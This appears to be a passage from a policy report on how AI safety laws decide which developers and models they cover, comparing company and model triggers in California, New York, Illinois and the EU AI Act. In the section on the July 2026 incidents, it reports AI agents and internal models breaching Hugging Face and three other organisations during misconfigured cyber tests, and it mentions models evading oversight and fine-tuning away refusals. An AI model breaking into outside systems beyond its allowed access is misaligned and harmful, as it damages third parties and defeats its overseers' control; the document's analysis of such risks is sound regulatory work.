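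They argue that much of the risk comes from a developer's activities as a whole. A company might fail to stop a foreign government from stealing a secret training method, or hire somebody who sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In one of their examples, a highly capable agent lacks knowledge of how to make biological threats, but its developer also owns a weaker model that has it. A rule based on examining each model separately could miss all these risks.

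They also expect a company test to remain effective longer than a model test as the technology changes. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, but was almost certainly below the compute threshold in California's SB 1047. A test based on company spending would have covered OpenAI regardless of how it built the model.

American law already regulates banks and insurers largely as companies, because their products change quickly and a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug law mostly regulates products, because what a drugmaker does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug more dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drugmakers.

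A company trigger also avoids a perverse incentive. If a dangerous ability brings a model under the law, its developer has a reason not to test for dangerous abilities. A company covered because of its spending stays covered whatever its tests find.

The trigger doesn't determine what a covered company would have to prove safe. Requiring a safety case for every spam filter it builds would be unreasonable. For disclosure, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regular reports, plus an extra one whenever the company makes a major decision that is likely to increase capabilities substantially or create a serious risk. An affirmative burden could apply to the same decisions, although officials and companies would then argue about which ones were major. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the duties should be.

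### Small firms, revenue and ownership

A small firm can build a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a trigger based on the company may be inadequate if many developers come to have models with dangerous abilities, and they admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier.

Their spending threshold would also go out of date. Each year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three, at the lowest published rate of efficiency improvement, and a dollar buys about 49% more chip performance. Together these would cut training costs by a factor of about 4.5 a year, so a $1 billion training run would cost about $220 million after one year and $50 million after two. The company test therefore tracks the leading developers much better than it tracks a known danger.

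Revenue is a weaker measure than research spending because it doesn't indicate risk. A laboratory that has raised $3 billion from investors but sells nothing has no revenue, while a supermarket chain has billions. Research spending at least pays for the work that could produce a dangerous model. Anthropic's 2026 proposal accepts either measure, so it could cover the laboratory because of its research spending.

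A company could also divide its research among subsidiaries to keep each one below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. Partial ownership is harder to classify. If a cloud company owns 30% of a startup and supplies all its chips, lawyers could argue for a long time about whether it controls the startup.

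### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers of these models would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid critical harms, such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Both thresholds applied to the model rather than the company, so a startup that spent $150 million on a training run above the compute threshold would have had the same duties as Google.

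Whether a model met the cost condition depended on the price of computing. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips at 40% of their peak speed. If an hour costs $2, the run costs $140 million and the model is covered. If the price falls to $1, the same run costs $70 million and the model is exempt.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

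A year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which doesn't solve that problem. It keeps the 10^26 threshold but replaces the cost test with a test of the company's revenue. Under the law's text, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), anyone who trains a model above that threshold is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. The definition sets no ownership percentage for control.

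Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use to the state.

The legislature accepted in its findings that the models this leaves out, those from smaller companies or behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

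The revenue test also reacts slowly. If a developer earns $400 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027, it doesn't become a large frontier developer until January 2028.

### New York and Illinois

New York started with a test closer to SB 1047's. The original RAISE Act applied to models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. An analysis on the legal publishing site JD Supra says the Act also covered distilled models, which learn from a larger model, if their compute cost more than $5 million. The Act defined a "large developer" as one that had spent over $100 million in total on compute to train frontier models, and it exempted accredited universities doing academic research.

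Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments she signed in March 2026 replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The new definition of a frontier model, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), doesn't mention distillation. A $6 million distilled model that the first version would have covered is therefore exempt unless training it took more than 10^26 operations.

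| Law | Condition on the model | Company condition for the heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in training cost | None |
| RAISE Act, original version | The same, or a distilled model costing over $5 million | Over $100 million in total spent on computing to train frontier models |
| SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in revenue the previous year, with affiliates |

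Illinois adopted the same double condition and added audits. Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the audit requirement begins in January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The version passed by the state senate, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see material the developer removed from its public documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report.

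These audits check whether a company complied with the law, including whether it followed its own safety plan. A company with a weak plan could pass by following it, so an audit is much weaker evidence of safety than a safety case.

The Senate's version also requires large frontier developers to file a statement every year. Those that are privately held must list everyone who owns 5% or more, which would help officials trace affiliates. The version's civil penalties for missing reports and audits apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that failed to report an incident would not face them.

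Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard because developers of advanced models operate across the country. This shared standard simplifies compliance, but also means a developer exempt in one of these states is usually exempt in the others.

### Two invented developers

Suppose Larder, a supermarket group with $40 billion in revenue, trains a general-purpose model to answer customers' questions. The training run takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP and costs $280 million, out of a yearly AI research budget of $400 million. Thorough tests find no dangerous abilities.

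Helix, a biotechnology startup, has 25 employees and $8 million in revenue. It trains a protein-design model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP for about $4 million, and the model could help somebody design a dangerous pathogen.

| Test | Larder (harmless model) | Helix (dangerous model) |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Covered | Exempt |
| The three state laws | Covered, with the heaviest duties | Exempt |
| $1 billion in yearly research spending | Exempt | Exempt |

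The double condition misclassifies both developers. Lowering the revenue threshold wouldn't bring Helix under the laws, because they cover only foundation models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Helix's model used far less compute and may be too specialised to count as a foundation model.

Now suppose investors give Helix enough money to train a dangerous general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Helix becomes a frontier developer, but its revenue is still $8 million. It would have to publish the model's intended uses but not an assessment of catastrophic risk. Under a disclosure law, this exemption means that the public has no risk assessment to read. If an affirmative burden used the same conditions, Helix could release the model without showing that it was safe.

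The revenue condition does protect companies that might not survive the largest expenses. Larder's safety case would waste money, but Larder can afford it. A lawmaker could give Helix much of the same protection by keeping it under the burden and paying for some of its tests.

### Counting users

The factors in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act include a model's reach as well as its autonomy. The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it. The number of registered end-users is a separate factor, with no stated threshold.

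Counting business users gives a sole trader the same weight as a bank with 50,000 employees. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes counting the people who directly interact with a model. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot but not someone who only reads an article the chatbot wrote. Counting such readers would make nearly everyone online a user of every major model.

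Their method has several steps:

1. Any company that gives a large enough number of people access to general-purpose models, whether or not it built them, reports monthly figures for each model. They expect a reporting threshold in the thousands of users, which would bring in hundreds of companies.
2. For apps and websites, the company counts registered users who sent more than a set number of requests that month. Where people don't have to register, it counts internet addresses.
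3. For access through an API, a connection that lets other software use the model, it counts the accounts that made more than the set number of requests.
4. The regulator adds up the figures for each model and compares the total with a second threshold, probably in the millions.

The number of API accounts can greatly understate how many people use a model through the API. Suppose a model has 3 million users in its developer's own app and 20,000 API accounts, one of which belongs to a homework app with 1.5 million users. The developer's figures add up to 3.02 million. If the homework app also reports its users, the total is 4.52 million. Some people will be counted twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect this to make little difference.

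They reject surveys because most people don't know which version of a model they are using. They also reject download counts, which don't show how many people use a model. They would base reporting requirements on user numbers rather than company size, since a small company can serve many people. Nobody has the data to set either threshold well, so they suggest collecting reports for several months first.

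A developer could stay below the threshold by dividing its users among several models if each model's users were counted separately. If 6 million people were spread evenly over four similar versions, each would have 1.5 million users, and a threshold of 2 million would cover none of them. A regulator could prevent this by adding together the users of closely related versions.

### Harms that grow with users

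Some harms are small for each person but add up. Suppose a chatbot's political slant changes the opinion of one user in a thousand. With 10,000 users it changes 10 people's minds, and with 100 million it changes 100,000, which could decide a close election. Röttger and colleagues give similar examples involving gender stereotypes, cultural uniformity and false claims about climate change, and they think such harms are almost certainly happening already. A model doesn't have to be especially capable to cause them. Deliberate manipulation, where a company or an intruder alters the answers that everyone receives, also does more harm when there are more users.

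Dependence also becomes more serious as more people and businesses rely on the same model, because they all lose it at once if it fails. Röttger and colleagues believe that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but their study leaves out models used in critical settings such as hospitals and financial systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who are more worried, describe a system with hundreds of millions of users that handles billions of dollars of commerce a day, where one successful attack on the model could make countless other systems fail. The number of users is a poor guide to this danger too, because a model that runs part of the electricity grid may have only a few hundred.

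The more users a model has, the more likely it is that one of them is malicious, and a biological weapon requires only one capable user. If one person in 10 million would try to build such a weapon, a model with 1 million users has an expected 0.1 of them, and one with 100 million has 10. But a user threshold would exempt little-known models with weak safeguards, as well as models that nobody outside the company uses. Attackers could look for the first kind or steal the second.

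The number of users is also known only after release, which is too late for a burden that must be met beforehand. By the time a model crosses the threshold, millions of people may depend on it, and withdrawing it would itself cause harm. The regulator could let the model stay available while its developer gathered evidence about bias, manipulation and what would happen if the service failed. The developer would still have to test before release whether the model could help with weapons, whatever the number of users.

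## When coverage begins and who is covered after a model is modified

An affirmative safety burden can begin at several points in a model's life. The later it begins, the more the developer knows about the model, but the more harm the model may already have done.

| Starting point | What the developer knows by then | What it doesn't know yet |
|---|---|---|
| Planned training run | Expected compute and cost, its own revenue and research spending | What the model will be able to do |
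| During training | Compute used so far, test results from unfinished versions | Abilities that later training and tools will add |
| Internal deployment | Test results for the trained model, the permissions staff will give it | How outsiders would use it |
| Release | Intended uses, the highest level of autonomy the product allows | Number of users, what customers will build |
| Major update | Actual uses, number of users, past incidents | What the new version will change |

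For the EU's compute threshold, the European Commission expects providers to estimate a model's training compute before the large pre-training run starts, since they have to reserve the chips in advance anyway. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute during and after training, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold.

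A full safety case would have to come later, once there is a model to test. Until then, a developer could show that its security would prevent theft of the model, state which tests it will run and when, and commit to stopping if the results pass a set level.

The Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the start of pre-training as part of the same model's lifecycle. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess that risk continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closer to an affirmative burden, because signatories may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable (quoted in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the research organisation Apollo Research; Pistillo, 2025). But the signatories make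 that determination themselves, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that they also define what counts as acceptable.

### The incidents of July 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. According to the OpenAI technical report quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported.

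A burden that began at release would not have applied to the internal models in either case. It could have applied to a model already on sale, but a safety case for release describes how customers use the model with the company's safeguards in place, so a cyber test needs its own safety argument.

A burden that began at internal deployment might also have missed these incidents if the law treated testing as a step before deployment. To cover them, the burden would have to begin when anyone first gives the trained model tools and a possible route to outside computers.

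Models can stay internal for a long time. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Kwon and Casper add that companies often internally use versions without the usual refusals, and may let these versions change code or start training runs. An internal model can therefore be more dangerous than the version customers later receive.

### In-house models under the EU AI Act

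The EU AI Act doesn't explicitly mention internal deployment. Article 2 applies the Act to providers that place AI *systems* on the EU market or put them into service. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's "own use in the Union", so an AI system that a company builds for its own European staff is plausibly within the Act. But the duties on systemic risk apply to *models*, and Article 2 mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market.

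On a narrow reading, a model that never leaves the company escapes those duties. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports this reading, because it leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Pistillo gives three replies:

1. Recital 97 says that when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. An internal agent needs tools, permissions and other software around the model, so most useful internal deployments would qualify.
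2. "Placing on the market" could include supplying a model for use in the provider's own business. The Commission's guidelines partly agree. They include internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU.
3. The narrow reading has an odd result. The Act would cover an in-house system built on a weak, specialised model, but not one built on the company's most capable general-purpose model.

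Pistillo finds the first reply more persuasive than the second, which stretches the ordinary meaning of "market". Kwon and Casper rely on the same recital. Andrš also concludes that companies cannot assume that what stays in-house is out of scope.

However, a recital can only help interpret the Act's articles. Recital 97 also says that the model duties should not apply to models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a company's next product seems essential, while one that summarises staff meetings does not. An experimental research model is harder to classify.

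Article 2(6) also exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Commentators disagree about whether using AI to develop better AI counts as science. Pistillo compares the Act with the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes scientific research, done under controlled conditions and with less than a tonne of a substance a year, from research aimed at products. By that analogy, a small model trained to demonstrate a safety failure would be exempt, but an agent that helps design a company's next commercial model would not. Others compare the Act with EU data protection law, which counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific research. That comparison would make the exemption much wider.

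A provider could also run its internal system only in California and argue that it is not for use "in the Union". Pistillo replies that the Act also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, so sending the system's research results to staff in a European office might bring it under the Act. A company with no staff in the EU could more easily stay outside the Act.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, so it may have covered the July evaluation. Kwon and Casper think the exemption covers only work done before *any* deployment, including an internal one. On their reading, it would have ended if OpenAI's staff were already using the research model in their work, but it might still have applied if only evaluators had run the model.

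OpenAI disclosed the attack to the Commission's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The Commission could not have punished a failure to report in July, because its enforcement powers did not begin until August (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

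The broader reading is stronger for models that staff rely on to build commercial products. It is much weaker for a research model that only testers have run, which is the kind a safety burden would most need to reach early. A statute could avoid the dispute by explicitly naming internal use and testing.

### Internal use under American laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act explicitly address internal use. Both define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so the public report on a new model is due only at release. But large frontier developers must also explain how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and must review those assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company.

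Neither law defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper note that the meaning could depend on how long or how much staff use the model, how closely it connects to other systems, or how much the company relies on its output. Five researchers with an agent that can start training runs might pose more risk than 3,000 employees with a writing assistant, but a definition based on the number of users would cover only the assistant.

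Kwon and Casper also found differences in what the two states can learn:

| Rule | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential summaries of risk from internal use | Every quarter | Every quarter |
| Normal deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Registration of large frontier developers | None | Before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, renewed every two years |
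| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |

Officials can learn from New York's register which companies to watch, but not which models those companies run internally. The quarterly reports in both states are summaries that leave out the underlying test results, and the laws give officials no independent way to check them.

A 2025 federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Energy Department request a developer's code, training data and model. But its ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only when the model left the developer's custody. A company that kept its model in-house could ignore the programme, and officials might never learn that the model existed.

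Quarterly reports also suit products with clear versions better than internal models, which developers can change every day. Under both state laws, the company decides which changes are large enough to disclose. Suppose it discloses any change that raises a model's score on a dangerous-capability test by at least 10 percentage points, and it updates the model weekly. Twelve updates of 2 points each would add 24 points in a quarter without any disclosure. If the company had to compare each version with the last one it assessed, instead of the previous week's, it would have to disclose the fifth update.

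### The one-third rule

The European Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as the responsible provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

If the modifier doesn't know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. Suppose a company spends 2 × 10^24 FLOP on a modification:

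| Original model | Original compute (FLOP) | One-third line (FLOP) | Does the company become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Model with systemic risk, compute unknown | Unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Other general-purpose model, compute unknown | Unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | Yes |

The Commission uses a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. By the parameter method, 2 × 10^24 FLOP is enough to train Llama 3.1 405B on about 0.8 trillion extra tokens, or DeepSeek-V3 on about 9 trillion. The same amount of compute can therefore change DeepSeek-V3 much more.

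A new provider's duties, such as documenting the added training data, are mostly limited to the modification. If the original model has systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier takes on the duties to assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold, and its *General FAQ* tells developers that most fine-tuning will not make them providers.

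That is good for small companies, but the one-third threshold is too high to identify dangerous changes. If an outside company had done the post-training that gave DeepSeek's R1 much of its reasoning ability, which used about 20% of the model's compute, it would have stayed below the threshold. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests would probably take far less. The rule also uses the Commission's narrower count of compute, which excludes generating training data, so a company could greatly improve a model through reinforcement learning and count only a small part of the compute it used.

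Several companies can also modify a model in turn. If three each add 30% of the original training compute, together they add 90%, but none exceeds the threshold on its own.

### Judging a modification by its effects

Another of the Joint Research Centre's October 2025 studies proposes a framework for deciding whether a modified model counts as a new one based on how its behaviour has changed, instead of how much compute the modification used.

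A regulator could apply this idea by giving the same tests to the original and the modified model. Suppose the original completes 5% of a set of cyberattack tasks because it refuses most of them, and a version fine-tuned with 0.5% of the original compute completes 60%. The fine-tuned version would count as a minor modification under the one-third rule but as a new model under a behavioural rule.

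But nobody can run the tests until the modifier finishes its work, and somebody has to pay for them. The result also depends on what the tests measure. Training a chatbot to answer in rhyme would change nearly every answer without making the chatbot more dangerous, so tests for a safety burden should focus on dangerous abilities and on whether the safeguards still work. A regulator could require a few cheap tests for any fine-tuned version offered to the public and keep the one-third rule for documentation.

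### Agents built on another company's model

Many small companies connect to a larger company's model without modifying it, and add instructions, tools and an interface. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the larger company remains the provider of the model, and the small company becomes the provider of the system built on it. A startup that builds a travel-booking agent this way has to meet whatever duties apply to its agent, but it does not have to evaluate the underlying model for systemic risk.

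This division roughly follows what each company knows. Under an affirmative burden, the developer could supply evidence about the model's abilities, since it knows how it trained the model and what the model can do at its best. The startup could show that its own controls work, since it knows which accounts the agent can use and who approves its actions. Each would depend on the other, because the developer cannot test every tool that customers might add, and the startup cannot judge its controls without knowing which of the model's abilities they have to contain.

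If a startup builds a system on a non-EU developer's model and puts the system on the EU market, the developer normally counts as the model's provider. But if the developer has clearly excluded the EU market, the startup becomes the provider of both the system and the model. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that the guidelines don't explain how a developer must state this exclusion. Under an affirmative burden, the startup would have to prove the model safe without having seen how it was trained. It probably couldn't, so the rule would in practice keep the model out of the EU.

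### Models with public weights

Anyone who has a model's weights (its trained parameters) can run and change it on their own computers. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor users, block criminals or withdraw the model, so release is the last point at which a safety burden can prevent harm.

Users can remove a public model's refusals by fine-tuning it, and they don't have to install the developer's monitoring software, so the safety case can't rely much on either safeguard. The developer would mostly have to argue that the model can't cause serious harm, even after someone has trained it further to do so. A capability trigger for such models should use the score after this extra training.

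The EU AI Act relaxes some duties for providers of open-source models. They don't have to prepare technical documentation for officials or for companies that build on the model, and foreign providers don't need a representative in the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. These exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk, so the provider of an open-source model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP normally has the same duties as the provider of a closed one.

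To qualify, a developer must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model for free, according to the European Commission. A licence does not qualify if it limits use to research or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. These conditions protect openness but have little bearing on how dangerous a model is, because a criminal who has downloaded the weights can ignore the licence.

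A developer that uploads its model to another company's repository remains the provider. Someone who downloads the model and changes it can become the provider of the new version, but may publish it anonymously or from a country where the regulator has no power. A regulator who wants evidence about such versions would have to get it from the original developer before the weights become public.

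## How the EU decides which models pose systemic risk

Under the EU AI Act, training compute largely determines whether the provider or the European Commission has to make the case about a model's systemic risk. Above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must report the model to the Commission, and the model counts as having systemic risk unless the provider persuades the Commission that it doesn't. Below that threshold, it is mostly up to the Commission to justify classifying the model as a systemic risk.

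### The two routes

The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments, gives two ways for a general-purpose model to count as having systemic risk:

- It has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes this if training took more than 10^25 FLOP.
- The Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to that, taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII.

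Under the first route, a provider must also report a model that matches the leading models, even if training took less than 10^25 FLOP. This could cover models like OpenAI's o4-mini, which probably took less than that but scored almost as well as Grok 4. But a provider could easily claim not to have known that its model matched the leading ones, because the Act doesn't specify which tests count.

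The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out the procedure, which places the burden of proof differently at each step:

| Step | Who has to show something | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Notice, within two weeks | Provider | That the model has met the capability condition or will meet it |
| Rebuttal, sent with the notice | Provider | That the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk |
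| Answer to the rebuttal | Commission | Only that the provider's arguments are not good enough |
| Designation of an unreported model | Commission | That the model presents systemic risk |
| Designation under Annex XIII | Commission | That the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities |
| Request for reassessment | Provider | Objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation |

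The Commission can designate an unreported model if nobody knew that it met the requirements or if the provider failed to report it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*. The Commission first has to find out that the model exists, which may be harder than proving anything about it if the model was trained in secret.

### Rebutting the presumption

Article 51 presumes that a model above the compute threshold has high-impact capabilities. One way a provider can contest its classification is to try to show that its model doesn't have them. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, confirms that the provider bears this burden. This argument might suit a merged model that passes the threshold only because the Commission adds up the compute of the original models. The provider could submit test results comparing the merged model with the leading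 models.

The provider's other argument under Article 52 is that its model meets the capability condition but, because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. This is harder to win, since recital 111 of the EU AI Act treats high capabilities as the source of systemic risk. A provider might argue, for example, that it kept all material on biology and hacking out of the training data. A filter that runs separately from the model would be harder to describe as one of the model's own characteristics.

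The article doesn't suspend the provider's duties while the Commission considers the rebuttal, so a provider gains little by submitting a weak one. Because the article also sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, a provider with a strong case could finish training the model, and even release it, before learning whether the rebuttal had succeeded.

A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for reassessment after six months. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again. Because the standard is relative, a competitor's progress might count as a new reason to reassess, even if the designated model hasn't changed. Article 52 gives no similar right to a provider whose model passed the compute threshold, even if the model has fallen far behind the leading ones.

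### When notice should fall due

The two weeks start when the model meets the condition or when "it becomes known that it will be met". *Training Compute Thresholds*, the study by Erben and colleagues for the Joint Research Centre, identifies six points at which a developer might know this:

| Stage | Timing | What the developer knows | Drawback of giving notice then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the infrastructure | 3–12 months before training | Rough size of the model, maximum compute available | Very uncertain |
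| Designing the model | 1–3 months before | Design, amount of data, preliminary training plan | Still quite uncertain |
| Small-scale experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Tested design and settings | The method may still change |
| Committing resources to the main run | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and resources | Little time for the regulator to prepare |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of compute use | The developer has already committed the money |
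| End of training | Usually 2–6 months after the start | Exact total | Too late for prevention |

Erben and colleagues recommend the fourth stage, when the developer can make a confident estimate but hasn't yet spent most of the compute. But their timing is inconsistent. In the study's summary, they suggest that developers are usually certain one to three weeks before training, yet they place the first notice three to four weeks before it.

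These differences matter because the Act allows up to two weeks for notice. Suppose a company commits its chips on 1 March and starts training on 8 March. If it takes the full two weeks, the Commission is notified on 15 March, a week into the run. The Act also requires notice "without delay", so a company that waited for no good reason would be in breach. But the Commission would have to show when the company knew.

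Early notice also makes rebuttal difficult for the provider. Article 52 lets it present its arguments with the notification, but at that stage there is no model to test. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that the provider could compare the planned model's design and functions with those of existing models. They also propose a more detailed notice after training and another when the model is final. If the Commission accepted arguments with these later notices, the provider could support them with test results.

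Erben and colleagues propose that the first notice include the shortest and longest likely training times and the dates of the main milestones. They also mention asking developers to predict how the finished model will do on certain tests. If the predictions turned out badly wrong, the regulator would have reason to doubt the developer's other claims about the model.

Some developers may start updating their models continuously instead of training them in separate runs. There would then be no single moment when they committed resources. The study suggests requiring them to give notice when they adopt a training plan they expect to cross the threshold within a set period.

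### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. The panel must give its facts and reasons, but suspicion is a much lower standard than the one a provider must meet in a rebuttal.

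The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the procedure:

1. Members may start preparing an alert on their own initiative.
2. A majority of all members must support it. With 60 members, that means 31 votes.
3. The Commission's AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert. If it asks for more information, the alert doesn't count as complete until the panel provides it.
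4. The AI Office then requests information from the provider, evaluates the model, asks the provider to take measures, or closes the alert.

The panel therefore can't designate a model or force the Commission to do so. It also depends on the AI Office to get information from providers. A member working on a panel task can request documents from a provider if a third of the members agree, but the AI Office may refuse a request it considers unnecessary or disproportionate.

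Article 52's description of designation mentions only alerts about a concrete risk, the first of the two grounds for an alert, whereas Article 51 has no such limit. The difference looks like a drafting slip and probably matters little, because the Commission could respond to an alert on the other ground by designating the model on its own initiative.

### The Annex XIII criteria and ESM3

ESM3 is a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user enters part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* argues that the Commission should designate it. Here is how ESM3 compares with the seven criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a compliance company's copy of the annex:

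| Criterion | ESM3 | Supports designation? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 1.4, 7 or 98 billion, depending on the version | Weakly |
| Quality or size of the data | 771 billion tokens, about a twentieth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B | Weakly |
| Training compute | About 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, a ninth of the threshold | Weakly |
| Types of input and output | Protein sequences, structures and functions | Strongly, since the annex gives biological sequences as an example |
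| Test results, adaptability, autonomy and tools | Among the leading protein-design models and able to do several tasks without much retraining, but doesn't act independently | Partly |
| Reach, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Unknown | Unknown |
| Number of registered end-users | Unknown, and anyone can download the smallest version | Unknown |

The annex doesn't assign weights to the criteria or set a passing score. Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment, so the Commission could rely mainly on one or two criteria. The fourth criterion refers to state-of-the-art thresholds for each type of input and output, which would let the Commission compare ESM3 with other biological models instead of with chatbots.

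The paper argues that ESM3 is dangerous by dividing a biological attack into seven steps and finding that the model could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building the agent and turning it into a weapon. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of completing each step. The chance of completing all seven is about 1 in 4,600. If a model raises the chance at four of the steps to 45%, the overall chance becomes about 1 in 900, or about five times as high.

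But the paper describes its ratings as subjective, and no experiment supports them. It also treats obtaining materials, getting into a laboratory and avoiding detection as a single step. If most attackers fail at that step, making the other steps easier adds little to the risk. The paper cites other researchers who consider current biological tools unlikely to increase the real-world risk.

The paper also attributes 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the 1.4-billion-parameter model, which it focuses on because anyone can download it. That figure probably describes the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. By the parameter method, training the 1.4-billion-parameter model once through 771 billion tokens would take only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. It would need about 165 passes through the data to reach the stated total, while the largest version would need fewer than three.

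This weakens the case for designating the small, downloadable version, whose training compute would be below even the Commission's 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models, by a factor of about 15. The legal case for designating the largest version is stronger, but users can reach that version only through a service with safety filters. Designation would also come too late to control the copies of the small version that people have already downloaded.

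### Whether ESM3 is general-purpose

However dangerous ESM3 is, the Commission can't designate it unless it is a general-purpose model. The Act requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but doesn't define either phrase. Recital 98 supports treating ESM3 as general, because it indicates that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision, should count. ESM3 can also generate new protein sequences, predict structures, find sequences that fit a given structure and label a protein's functions. Whether these are distinct tasks or variations on one task depends on how broadly the Commission reads "distinct tasks".

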